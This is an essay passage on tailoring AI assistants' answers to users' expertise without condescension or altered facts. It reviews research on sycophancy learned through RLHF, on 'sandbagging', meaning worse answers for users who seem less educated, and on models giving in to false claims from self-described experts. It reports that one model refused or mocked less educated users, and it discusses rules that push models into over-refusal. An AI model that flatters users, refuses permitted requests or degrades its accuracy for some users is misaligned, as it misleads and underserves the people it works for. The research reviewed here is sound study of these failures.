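*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested how well models follow such rules. It used 46 rules from OpenAI, including the one on condescension, 49 from Anthropic and 23 that Google's researchers wrote for an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. For each rule, GPT-4.1 wrote prompts based on situations where a model might break it. A judge model scored the answers, and the scores guided the next round of prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per rule, 2,360 in all, and gave them to 16 models from six developers. Judge models then marked each answer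 as compliant or not, using the rule and examples of good and bad answers.

When each company's own model both answered the prompts and judged the answers, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These are averages over many rules. The score for any one rule, such as the one on condescension, comes from only 20 prompts, so a model that follows a rule 80% of the time could easily score anywhere from about 62% to 98% on it.

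The judge models' verdicts are also uncertain. Three people checked 60 of the answers against OpenAI's rules, and Ahmed and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The three pairs of people scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. The researchers think these scores are low partly because most answers complied, which lowers kappa, and they note that the judge models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other. But people agreed so little that this is weak evidence for the models' reliability, and people are likely to disagree more about a rule on tone than about most rules.

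Ahmed and colleagues examined two other rules that bear on condescension. The first, from OpenAI, asks for short refusals that don't preach. Models from other companies did badly on it, often because they lectured the user. The second, on emergencies, tells models to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. Judges failed every model that gave CPR instructions for an unconscious swimmer, although the instructions could have saved a life. A judge that takes "without over-explaining" just as literally might fail an answer for defining "NSAID" to someone who needs the definition.

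OpenAI's own test handles this risk better. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote a short marking guide for each of 596 prompts, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts cover 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three prompts per clause, so the test can't measure condescension precisely either. But a marking guide can state what the user knows. For wording B, it could require an answer that uses "eGFR" without defining it.

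### Definitions that don't offend

A novice may need a definition that an expert would resent, and the assistant often doesn't know which of them it is answering. Leaving out definitions to be polite would overestimate some users, which does similar damage to underestimating them. The wording of the definition can solve much of the problem.

The assistant can define a term inside a sentence that tells every reader something useful. "NSAIDs, the painkillers that include ibuprofen, interact with lisinopril" explains the term to a novice while keeping the interaction as the main point, whereas "NSAIDs are painkillers" gives an expert only the definition. A five-word aside takes a second to read, but ten in one answer would start to get in an expert's way, as the notes on *Othello* did. The terms most worth defining are those readers need in order to tell whether a warning applies to them, which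 for ibuprofen are "NSAID" and "diuretic".

Longer explanations can go at the end, as in a layered answer, under a label that describes the content, such as "How the drugs affect the kidneys", so that anyone can decide whether to read on. If the label is "For beginners", readers have to classify themselves first, and some who need the explanation will skip it out of pride.

Finally, the assistant should write about the task rather than the person. It should write "An eGFR below 60 raises the risk", which suits any reader, instead of "You may not realise that your kidneys are weak". This is compatible with the argument that assistants should be open about what they infer, because an assistant can state what its answer assumes, as in "This assumes you know what eGFR measures", without saying what it thinks the user lacks. A user who doesn't know can then ask without having to dispute a judgment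 about herself.

### A condescending answer, edited

The invented reply to wording B in the left column contains all five habits and a brush-off. The right column, read from top to bottom, is the edited answer.

| Condescending line | Fault | Edited line |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question, and well done for checking first!" | Praise where the advice should be | "Don't add ibuprofen, even for a week, unless your doctor or pharmacist agrees." |
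| "You seem new to this, so I'll keep it simple." | Announces a guess, which her message contradicts | (Cut) |
| "Ibuprofen is a medicine for aches and pains, and it can upset your kidneys." | Defines the drug she named and blurs the danger | "It is an NSAID, and NSAIDs interact with lisinopril. Together they can worsen kidney function, occasionally as far as acute kidney failure, though the effect usually reverses." |
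| "Are you sure you read that eGFR correctly?" | Doubts her instead of using the number | "An eGFR of 58 already counts as reduced kidney function, which raises the risk. So does being elderly, dehydrated or on a diuretic (water tablet)." |
| "Just leave the tests to your doctor." | Keeps her out of her own care | "If you do take both, you'll need regular kidney tests, so ask when the next one is due. Ibuprofen can also weaken lisinopril's effect on your blood pressure." |
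| "The reason it matters is too technical to go into here." | Withholds the explanation | "Why it happens: both drugs lower the pressure that pushes fluid through the kidney's filters." |

The condescending version hints at one of the six required facts, and the edited version contains all six. The edit lengthens the answer from 58 words to 108 and raises its Flesch-Kincaid grade from about 4 to about 10. A developer who selected answers by readability score would therefore pick the condescending one.

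## Keeping the facts the same for every user

An assistant should adapt the form of its answers to the user's skill without changing the facts, but language models do not reliably do this. Signs that a user knows little can make a model's answers less accurate as well as simpler, and signs of expertise can make the model accept the user's mistakes.

Both failures are related to sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them or fits their beliefs at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a fault only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification, so a plain yes is the right answer to "Ibuprofen is an NSAID, right?"

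### How training can reward agreement

Companies usually refine a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns from their choices to give answers a score called the reward, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with a high reward. But raters can reward accuracy only when they recognise it. Someone who believes that any painkiller sold without a prescription is safe to take with any other medicine may prefer an answer that confirms this.

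In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues described how, if raters reward wrong answers that sound right to them, a model could learn to give such answers to anyone who seems unable to check. They called this sandbagging. To test for it, they put a short biography of a "very educated" or "very uneducated" user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, and reported worse answers for the uneducated user.

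Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training makes a model more sycophantic. For a simple case with only two possible answers, one that agrees with a false belief and one that corrects it, their result becomes

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βg)

Here g is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If raters choose the agreeing answer with probability P, the most common kind of reward model gives g = ln(P / (1 − P)). The numbers in the table are invented. They assume β = 2 and a model that agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training.

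| Raters | Chance they prefer the agreeing answer | g | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the false belief | 62% | 0.49 | 40% |
| Know the subject | 20% | −1.39 | 1.5% |

If novices rate answers to novices' questions and experts rate answers to experts' questions, a model that can tell the questions apart could learn both rows at once, which would be sandbagging. The result also depends on how often the model agreed with the false belief before training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would end at 2.6% in the top row, so the danger is greatest on questions where the model is uncertain.

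Models could also learn to defer to experts through the same process, because experts are usually right about their own subject and agreeing with them usually earns a high reward, deservedly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn a general link between agreement and reward even from ratings full of valid claims. Few experts state false beliefs, so the model gets little practice at correcting experts.

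The evidence that raters favour agreement is mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the answers in three public collections of human ratings. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and ties were the most common result in all three. Part of that preference was for agreeing with users who were right. On false claims about moral or personal matters, raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in one collection and disfavoured it by 2.3 in another. The researchers did not train a model on these ratings, so the study doesn't show how much sycophancy such training would produce.

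Automated judges can also encourage inappropriate agreement. Developers often have a language model score answers against written criteria, and criteria that seem kind can reward agreeing with the user. When the same researchers had a model write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on 20 such sets of criteria, picked because they seemed likely to cause problems, and on 20 opposite sets. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The difference is small, but a developer who wants an assistant to be gentle with beginners could easily write such criteria.

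### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, extended the sandbagging test to three publicly available models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They placed a short user biography before each of 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The biographies varied the user's education, level of English and country. For example, Dr Sharon Williams is a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate, while Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'". Alexei, from a Russian village, also had little schooling and writes broken English. For comparison, the models answered the same questions with no biography.

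On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than with no biography. On SciQ the drop for less educated users was clear only for Claude. Users who had little schooling and were also non-native speakers got the least accurate answers. To isolate the effect of schooling, the researchers then wrote pairs of biographies that kept the same hobbies and nearly the same language but changed the level of education. Claude 3 Opus gave these percentages of correct answers:

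| User in the biography | TruthfulQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 78.2 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 76.5 | 94.1 |
| American, less educated | 74.1 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 77.4 | 94.8 |
| Iranian, less educated | 66.2 | 69.3 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this narrower test. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with any biography than with none, and worse for the educated American (67.4%) than for the less educated one (74.3%). It looks more like the extra text distracted the model than like the model responded to the user's schooling.

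Refusals explain part of Claude's drop, because refused questions did not count as correct. Across the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users and 3.61% of questions with no biography. Neither trait alone had this effect, as Claude refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused questions from less educated foreign users no more often than questions with no biography. Claude told one user that a question's terms were technical and that "it seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions for other people.

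In the study's most quoted result, Claude used condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated ones. MIT News' *Study* also describes the figure as a share of refusals, not of all answers. Since Claude refused at most about 11% of questions from any group, mocking refusals probably made up around 5% of its answers to the users it treated worst. Poole-Dayan and colleagues may have defined refusal loosely, since some of the examples they print answer the question, including one that correctly names a bar graph in imitation Russian English.

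In several of those replies, Claude also seems to have played the person in the biography instead of answering them. One reply begins with a stage direction about speaking broken English and goes on to describe life "in my village". In another, Claude apologises for its own lack of schooling. Playing the person would lower its accuracy even if Claude made no judgement about what the user deserved, and a real user would still get a bad answer. But people seldom introduce themselves with a paragraph like Alexei's, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures that may have exaggerated the results.

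### Retests on other models

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) tried to replicate this result in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* and found no such effect. They put "very educated" and "very uneducated" biographies before 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand, and tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Accuracy fell by about 1% with either biography, and was 0.1% higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. The choice of questions may explain the conflicting results. Sandbagging should appear mainly on questions that involve a popular misconception, as in TruthfulQA, and few logic and arithmetic problems do.

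Newer models' accuracy on TruthfulQA still varies with the user's stated identity, though by less than Claude 3 Opus's did. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a one-line introduction such as "I am" followed by one of 18 identities. To avoid role-playing, they chose a wording that earlier work had found models don't mistake for their own character. Accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percentage points between identities. Across Llama and two other open models, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, factual accuracy varied more with education level than with race, religion, age, gender or career.

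Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to predict from Llama's internal state whether an answer was true. The best probes were right 86–87% of the time regardless of the user's identity. Llama seems to have had the same knowledge available for every user but to have used it differently when writing.

Other studies found similar effects, though they did not measure schooling. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Qwen3 changed their answers with the user's apparent identity in every application tested, including medical advice. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models from 2025 refused more often when users stated their identity. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) gave 34 open models writing requests in more and less fluent English. The models did not copy spelling mistakes, but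 their responses were clearly worse for the least fluent requests than for the most fluent.

Only one model, from 2024, therefore showed the very high refusal rate, but smaller differences in quality persist. The retests of models from 2025 and later covered only open models, so they don't show how the leading commercial assistants treat less educated users.

An assistant that remembers a user's skill is in effect keeping a user profile, so evidence about profiles in general is relevant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, messages containing doubtful claims, each written to suit an invented person. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model. The average rise was 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody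 else made little difference, and the effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A developer could therefore store the user's skill as a short instruction about wording and leave out the rest of the biography.

### Deference to users who claim expertise

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with users who pressed false medical claims. The researchers took 500 questions from US government health websites and wrote one plausible false claim for each, which a doctor checked. The user was a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson. In half the trials the false claim came with the question, and in the rest the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. The researchers ran each combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

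| User's stated role | Gave in when the claim came with the question | Gave in after answering correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| Nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| Medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| Physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |

The models accepted false claims from medical students more often than from nurses, which is strange if they defer more to people with more expertise. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a steadier pattern in three small models, whose accuracy fell further as the person giving the same wrong answer became more senior, from first-year student to board-certified physician. In both studies, the person's role changed how often the models accepted the same false claim.

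The rates also varied widely between models. After a correct first answer, gpt-oss-120B gave in 0.41% of the time and a version of DeepSeek R1 gave in 14.12% of the time, or 20.81% when the user was a physician. Invented sources made the models more likely to accept a claim that came with the question. But when the user challenged an earlier answer, the models gave in most often to a bare assertion (8.69%), and less often when the user cited several invented guidelines (5.67%). The models seem to have examined the sources more closely after they had already answered. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate after a challenge only from 7.80% to 6.30%.

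Some deference to experts is reasonable, which makes the fault harder to define. If an assistant is unsure whether two drugs interact, a nurse's opinion is evidence. Suppose that a nurse would say "it's fine" 90% of the time when two drugs don't interact and 30% of the time when they do (invented numbers). That opinion would lower an assistant's estimate of an interaction from 50% to 25%. But if the assistant is already 99% sure of an interaction from the drug label, the nurse's opinion lowers the estimate only to 97%, and the answer should stay the same. The nurse's stated role is still a good guide to which vocabulary to use.

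### Corrections that users miss

An assistant can fail to correct a false claim even when it doesn't agree with it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, responded to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The statements came from a multiple-choice exam, with a wrong option in place of the right one. In the novice version of the prompt, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement. In the expert version, a professor asked for academic papers about it. In a third version, the user asked directly whether the statement was true.

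The models often failed to apply their knowledge. Many objected less often when the user asked for search terms or papers than when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. They objected in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors, and typically said plainly that the claim was wrong in fewer than half of those objections. In the rest they only hinted, for example by calling the claim an oversimplification. Experts tended to get fewer plain corrections than novices, and speakers of Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba usually got only hints. In 29.4% of replies the model both affirmed the statement and objected to it, usually affirming it first. The student and the professor also asked for different things, so the comparison of novices with experts doesn't isolate the effect of expertise.

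The researchers then showed model replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated a false statement's accuracy before and after reading. For English and German speakers, only plain corrections reliably lowered the ratings. English speakers rated the statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of cases after a plain correction, and in 28.7% after a hint. Chinese speakers' ratings changed significantly only after replies that affirmed first and then hinted. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, with the objection in two or three of them, so many readers may have missed it. The participants were paid survey-takers, who had less reason to care about the facts than a student before an exam.

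Length and politeness can both hide a correction. An expert who gets a long, technical and deferential reply is at particular risk, because the reply depends on her picking up a hint.

### A kind tone with the same verdict

One response is to train assistants to be blunter, but that could remove something users value. Psychologists call a style receptive when it shows that the speaker has considered the other person's view, whether or not they agree. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that common tests of sycophancy confuse this style with giving in. They took top replies from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict, and had a language model rewrite the replies to be more receptive. The rewrites kept the original verdict 97.9% of the time but scored as considerably more sycophantic.

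In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original and rewritten replies, all of which told the poster they were in the wrong. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to those replies. For replies originally written by a model, which were already more receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points.

Instructing a model to be receptive changed its judgement as well as its tone. Isley and colleagues compared a model's verdicts on the same conflict when the poster told it and when a third person did. A score of 0.50 means the change of narrator favoured neither side, and a higher score means the model sided more with the poster. After the instruction, Claude Sonnet 5 moved from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models answered first and then rewrote the answer without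 changing its verdict, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies became much more receptive.

Zhang and colleagues arrived at nearly the same method for facts. Their system removes any identity that doesn't bear on the question, writes a neutral answer, and only then adjusts the style for the user. A final check compares the two versions, and if the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral one. Removing identities this way cut the variation in answer quality across identities by an average of 77%, and accuracy was about the same as for questions that mentioned no identity. Instructing the models to ignore identity was unreliable and sometimes increased the variation. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that instructions against sycophancy reduced agreement with false beliefs but sometimes turned correct answers into uncertain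 ones.

For the ibuprofen question, an assistant could first settle the six facts and any firmer advice, then write them up for a novice or an expert. When it removes personal details from the question, it must keep those that are medical facts. It can remove "I left school at fifteen" but must keep "I'm 74", because older people are at higher risk.

The two studies of tone don't necessarily conflict, even though hedging is part of a receptive style and hints failed to correct most readers. Isley and colleagues measured whether people liked a reply and expected others to listen to it, not whether it changed anyone's beliefs. Their replies also eventually gave a clear verdict. An assistant can sensibly combine the findings by stating the correction plainly in the first sentence and being kind in the rest.

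### What a simpler answer may leave out

Every answer leaves some facts out, whether it is written for a beginner or an expert, so keeping the facts the same cannot mean including all of them. An omission is acceptable if knowing the missing fact would not change what the reader does.

The test covers only omissions, so a writer may make a claim less specific for a novice, but whatever remains must still be true. "Ibuprofen can harm your kidneys if you take lisinopril" is accurate even though it leaves out how often this happens, while the shorter "Ibuprofen will harm your kidneys" is false.

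An assistant can't know exactly what its reader will do, so it has to consider everyone who might plausibly have sent the message. The table shows the test applied to the six required facts for a novice.

| Fact | What a reader might do without it |
|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an NSAID, and NSAIDs interact with lisinopril | Switch to naproxen, another NSAID |
| The two together can worsen kidney function, even to acute failure | Start taking both without asking anyone |
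| Some people are at higher risk | Take both while on a water tablet |
| The kidney effects usually reverse | Panic after two tablets and stop the lisinopril too |
| Anyone on both needs kidney checks | Take both for months without a blood test |
| NSAIDs can weaken lisinopril's effect | See a high reading and decide that lisinopril doesn't work |

All six facts stay. The fact that the effects usually reverse is the closest call, because few readers would act differently without it. The test rules out cutting it to scare novices away from ibuprofen, as a cautious writer might want to, because the purpose of the cut would be to change what the reader does.

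The answer can leave out the explanation of how the two drugs affect the kidney's filters. That explanation would help some readers see why dehydration is risky, but the example of a stomach bug does so in fewer words. The test allows other cuts for an expert, who doesn't need to be told that naproxen is also an NSAID because she would not make that mistake.

Taken literally, the test is too strict, since almost any fact could change what somebody somewhere does. A workable version weighs the harm against the reader's time:

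value of a fact = chance that leaving it out changes the reader's action × harm from that change

Suppose that one novice in ten would switch to naproxen if nobody explained the term "NSAID", and that the harm is 4 on the 0-to-6 scale. Explaining the term then prevents an expected harm of 0.4 per novice, which far outweighs the few seconds it takes to read. If explaining the kidney mechanism would change what one novice in 200 does, with the same harm at stake, it prevents only 0.02 and is probably not worth a paragraph. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to estimate real ones with pharmacists and patients.

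Checking whether an omission would change what the reader does works well for questions that lead to a decision, but badly for questions asked out of curiosity. A pupil who asks why the sky is blue will act the same way whatever the answer leaves out. For such questions, the test must also cover what the reader would go on to say or conclude. An omission fails if it would lead them to answer the next obvious question wrongly.

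### When the user says "I'm a nurse, it's fine"

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse, it's fine, I'll just take ibuprofen with my lisinopril this week." Her stated role is a fair cue to her domain skill, so the assistant can use clinical terms and skip definitions. Her claim that it's fine is wrong as a general statement, and she is about to act on it. The facts that an assistant might normally assume a nurse knows are therefore the ones it has to state:

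> Taking ibuprofen with lisinopril may not be safe. The label doesn't rule it out, but ibuprofen, like any NSAID, can worsen renal function when combined with lisinopril, occasionally causing acute renal failure, which is usually reversible. The risk is higher if you're elderly, volume-depleted, on a diuretic or have existing renal impairment, so it's best to check with your prescriber first if any of those applies. If you take both, you'll need periodic renal function tests, and your blood pressure may be less well controlled.

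The correction comes first and in plain words, so she doesn't have to find it among the details. The second sentence acknowledges what she gets right, and the reply never questions whether she is a nurse.

If she answers, "I've done this for twenty years, trust me," the assistant has more reason to think she is experienced but no new fact about the drugs or her kidneys. Models in Ping and colleagues' study most often abandoned a correct answer when it was challenged without evidence, as it is here. The assistant should keep its answer and can say so in a sentence. If she writes instead that she is 34, takes no diuretic and had an eGFR of 95 last month, the assistant can relax its advice.

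## Training a model to match its answers to the user

A prompt can tell a model to work out the facts first and then explain them to a novice, but models often fail to write at the requested level, and few users write such prompts. A developer may therefore want to train the model to match its answers to its users by default. The training companies already do is a poor way to teach this.

### Why ordinary preference data mislead

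*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes the usual way of collecting preferences. Annotators read a user's prompt and two answers from different models, choose the better answer, and mark how much better it is, from "marginally" to "significantly". The reward model learns from these choices.

The annotators who compare answers are not the users who asked the questions, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that the major companies employ full-time teams of them. An annotator who knows the word "renal" may prefer the 45-word expert answer as a reply to wording A, and one who doesn't may prefer the plain answer as a reply to wording B, but neither choice shows what the user needed. If most annotators like the intermediate answer whatever the message, the assistant earns the most reward by giving everybody that answer. Some datasets do record information about the annotators. *Diverging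 Preferences* (2024) describes one, MultiPref, that used annotators' university degrees as a sign of expertise, but a degree is weak evidence of skill in a particular subject.

Annotators also judge one exchange at a time, but matching depends on how a model's answers differ between users. A model that gives the same answer of medium difficulty to two users with different skill levels could be preferred over the alternative both times. Annotators don't see the user's next message either, so the model isn't penalized for an answer that would make a novice write back "What does renal mean?"

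Even if annotators and users were the same people, liking an explanation would not be the same as understanding it. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to judge whether short posts came from a person or an AI. A model gave them hints about what to look for in each post, but no verdict. The researchers trained one version of the model on 18,891 human choices between pairs of hints. People preferred its hints to those of untrained models 62.2% of the time, but judged only 54.0% of posts correctly with them, compared with 50.2% with no hints. This may be partly because people favoured longer hints. A hint more than 50 words longer than its rival won 58.7% of the time.

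*Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) found a similar split. People preferred explanations written in sentences to decision trees, but they made fewer mistakes in a row with the trees, which took longer to use. Sentences did better on most other measures, so preferences are some guide to what helps, but an unreliable one.

### Examples written from a specification

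The most direct alternative, supervised fine-tuning, is to write a description of what each kind of user needs, produce example answers that fit it, and train the model to imitate them. The results can be no better than the description. Cao and Huang, for example, specify that novices should get short answers without jargon and experts should get dense answers that open with the conclusion. That rule would count against the novice's ibuprofen answer, which was the longest of the three.

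A specification can also go wrong when a developer turns it into a score. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) used theories of learning to write tables that rate how well a teaching choice fits a learner. The choices included the difficulty of the content, the type of task and the amount of support. For each of 589 invented learners, they built a five-activity plan that scored as highly as possible, then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the plans.

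Training raised the average score from +0.05 to +0.42, on a scale from −1 to +1, for the 30 learners for whom an untrained model's plans had scored worst. Thirty-one trained educators, who did not know which model had written each plan, rated the untrained model's plans 4.46 out of 5 and the trained model's 3.03. The scores came from tables that rated each activity separately, so the highest-scoring plan repeated the same choices five times, and the model learned to do that. It also stopped adapting the type of task to the learner, and gave all 200 learners in a further test repeated practice, whatever they already knew.

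Repetition may not be the only reason ratings fell. The new plans also came with stock descriptions that hardly mentioned the learner, and the old plans came from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Untrained Qwen scored about the same as Gemini on the tables, but no educator rated untrained Qwen's plans.

### Preferences from readers of known skill

A developer could keep preference training but have both novices and experts choose between answers. It would test each annotator on the subject, show both groups the same pairs of answers, and train a reward model that receives the annotator's level along with the message and the answer. Testing annotators in every subject would be expensive, which may be why developers settle for degrees or self-ratings. Park and colleagues came close to this method when they collected satisfaction ratings from people who also took a quiz in each subject, but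 they sorted people by self-rating and did not train a model on the ratings.

The most useful data would be pairs on which two kinds of reader disagree. If novices and experts both prefer the same answer, it may simply be better written, and the model learns nothing about matching. Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, built such a dataset for explanations of fact-checks:

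1. A language model rewrote each explanation in four styles: direct, led by the evidence, led by the reasoning, and in plain language. A second check removed versions that changed the facts.
2. Another language model, playing a reader with a given profile, chose its favourite. It saw the four versions in four different orders, and the choice counted only if it picked the same one at least three times.
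3. The researchers kept pairs of profiles that preferred opposite versions of the same explanation, and trained a small model on both choices.
4. The trained model wrote new versions, the simulated readers ranked them, and the model trained again on the rankings.

Simulated readers preferred the small model's explanations to those of much larger general-purpose models, and the rewriting mostly preserved the facts. No real readers took part. The profiles also included demographic characteristics, so the method could teach a model stereotypes that an assistant should keep out of its estimate of the user's skill. Profiles that contained only a test score in the subject would avoid that problem.

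### Real tutoring sessions: TeachLM

Good human tutors match their explanations to their students, so a model might learn to do so by imitating them. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) drew on more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one sessions at Polygence, a company that Perczel and Chow founded, where tutors with advanced degrees guide students through projects lasting months. The researchers transcribed the recordings, removed personal details, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to play the tutor. They fine-tuned another model on the students' side of the conversations to simulate students for testing any tutor model.

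| Measure | Human tutors | Most models before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of the words | About 30% | 5–15% |
| Words each time the tutor speaks | 72 | 150–300 |
| Questions at once, when the tutor asks any | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| Turns before the session winds up | 150–160 | 30–80 |
| Facts learned about the student's background | 100% by definition | 40–45% |
| Checks coding skill before a coding project | Nearly always | 50–80% |

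Fine-tuning brought the models closer to the human level on all six measures. It doubled the student's share of the conversation and lengthened sessions by about half. The last two measures matter most for matching answers to the student, because they show whether the tutor finds out what the student knows. These two needed much more training to improve than the others and stayed well short of the human level.

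The measures describe how a tutor behaves, and nobody measured whether students learned more. Perczel and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by following simple rules, such as always asking about coding experience. Only the company's own staff, pretending to be students, tried the finished models. The data also come from long projects, in which a tutor has hours to get to know a student, so a model trained on them might ask the writer of wording A far more questions than a person with a headache wants to answer.

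### Google's LearnLM

Google has worked on the same problem for longer. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024) describes a series of tutoring models, each fine-tuned on a different mix of datasets, and explains that research on teaching offers no agreed set of best practices to train towards. According to *LearnLM* (2024), Google now instead collects examples and human preferences that show a model following a teacher's or developer's instructions about how to teach, and mixes them into the training of its main Gemini models. A teacher can then choose an instruction that suits the pupils, such as "use simple words and ask before explaining". This avoids having to define good teaching, but it helps only when somebody has written the instruction.

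Unlike the other methods here, this one has results from classrooms. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, describes a trial in which 165 pupils at five UK schools got help with maths from written hints, a human tutor, or LearnLM with a human tutor checking every message. After a session with LearnLM, pupils solved the first problem on the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's advantage over the human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points.

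Tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. Pacing was the most common reason for their edits, accounting for 44.3% of them. One tutor described LearnLM digging deeper into why an answer was right when the child already knew and wanted to move on. The tutors' edits corrected this kind of mismatch before it reached students, so the test results don't show its effect.

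A larger trial suggests that matching remains unsolved. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports on 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students. Half the classes had lessons that used Gemini's tutoring mode, and their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores. But students who started out stronger gained more, by 0.195 standard deviations for each standard deviation of earlier skill. The researchers suspect that motivation and difficulty with reading and computers held the weaker students back. Matching the assistant's wording to each student should have reduced at least the reading problem.

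It is also unclear how much special training adds. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), students received an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools, from either a human or one of 13 AI tutors. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with two short prompts, and on average they raised scores as much as the human tutors did. Some were Gemini models, whose skill may come partly from LearnLM's data, but others were not.

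### Practising on simulated users: CollabLLM

Reinforcement learning can also reward an answer for what happens after it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, do this with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user:

1. The assistant writes an answer at some point in a conversation.
2. The simulator, which knows the user's goal although the assistant does not, replies as the user would. The two continue for a few turns.
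3. A program scores the whole conversation.
4. The assistant repeats this with several possible continuations, and the average score becomes the reward for the original answer.

The score for a conversation is

task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

Task success measures whether the user got what they wanted, such as a correct solution. Length is the amount of text the user had to read and write, and λ sets the size of the penalty for it. A language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

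Wu and colleagues did not test skill levels, but their method could teach a model to match its answers to the user's skill without anyone labelling users as novices or experts. If the assistant gives the expert answer to wording A, a simulated novice has to ask what "renal" means and then what "volume depletion" means. These questions make the conversation longer, which lowers its score and therefore the reward for the expert answer.

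The researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on writing, coding and maths. The best-known variant solved 16.5% of the maths problems and passed 13.0% of the coding tests, compared with 12.5% and 11.0% for the original model with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions. In a study of 201 people writing documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%.

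The results of training depend on how closely the simulator resembles real users. In the TeachLM experiments, a model instructed to play a student wrote 66 words at a time to a GPT-4 tutor, while real students wrote about 26. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how such differences affect training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one assistant, changing only the simulator, and had 283 people compare the results. People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was fine-tuned on real users' messages, they preferred the trained assistant 58% of the time. In automated tests, using a larger role-playing model did not help.

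CollabLLM used a role-playing simulator and still did better with real people, so such simulators can work. But to teach matching, a simulator must convincingly imitate a user's lack of knowledge, which language models often fail to do.

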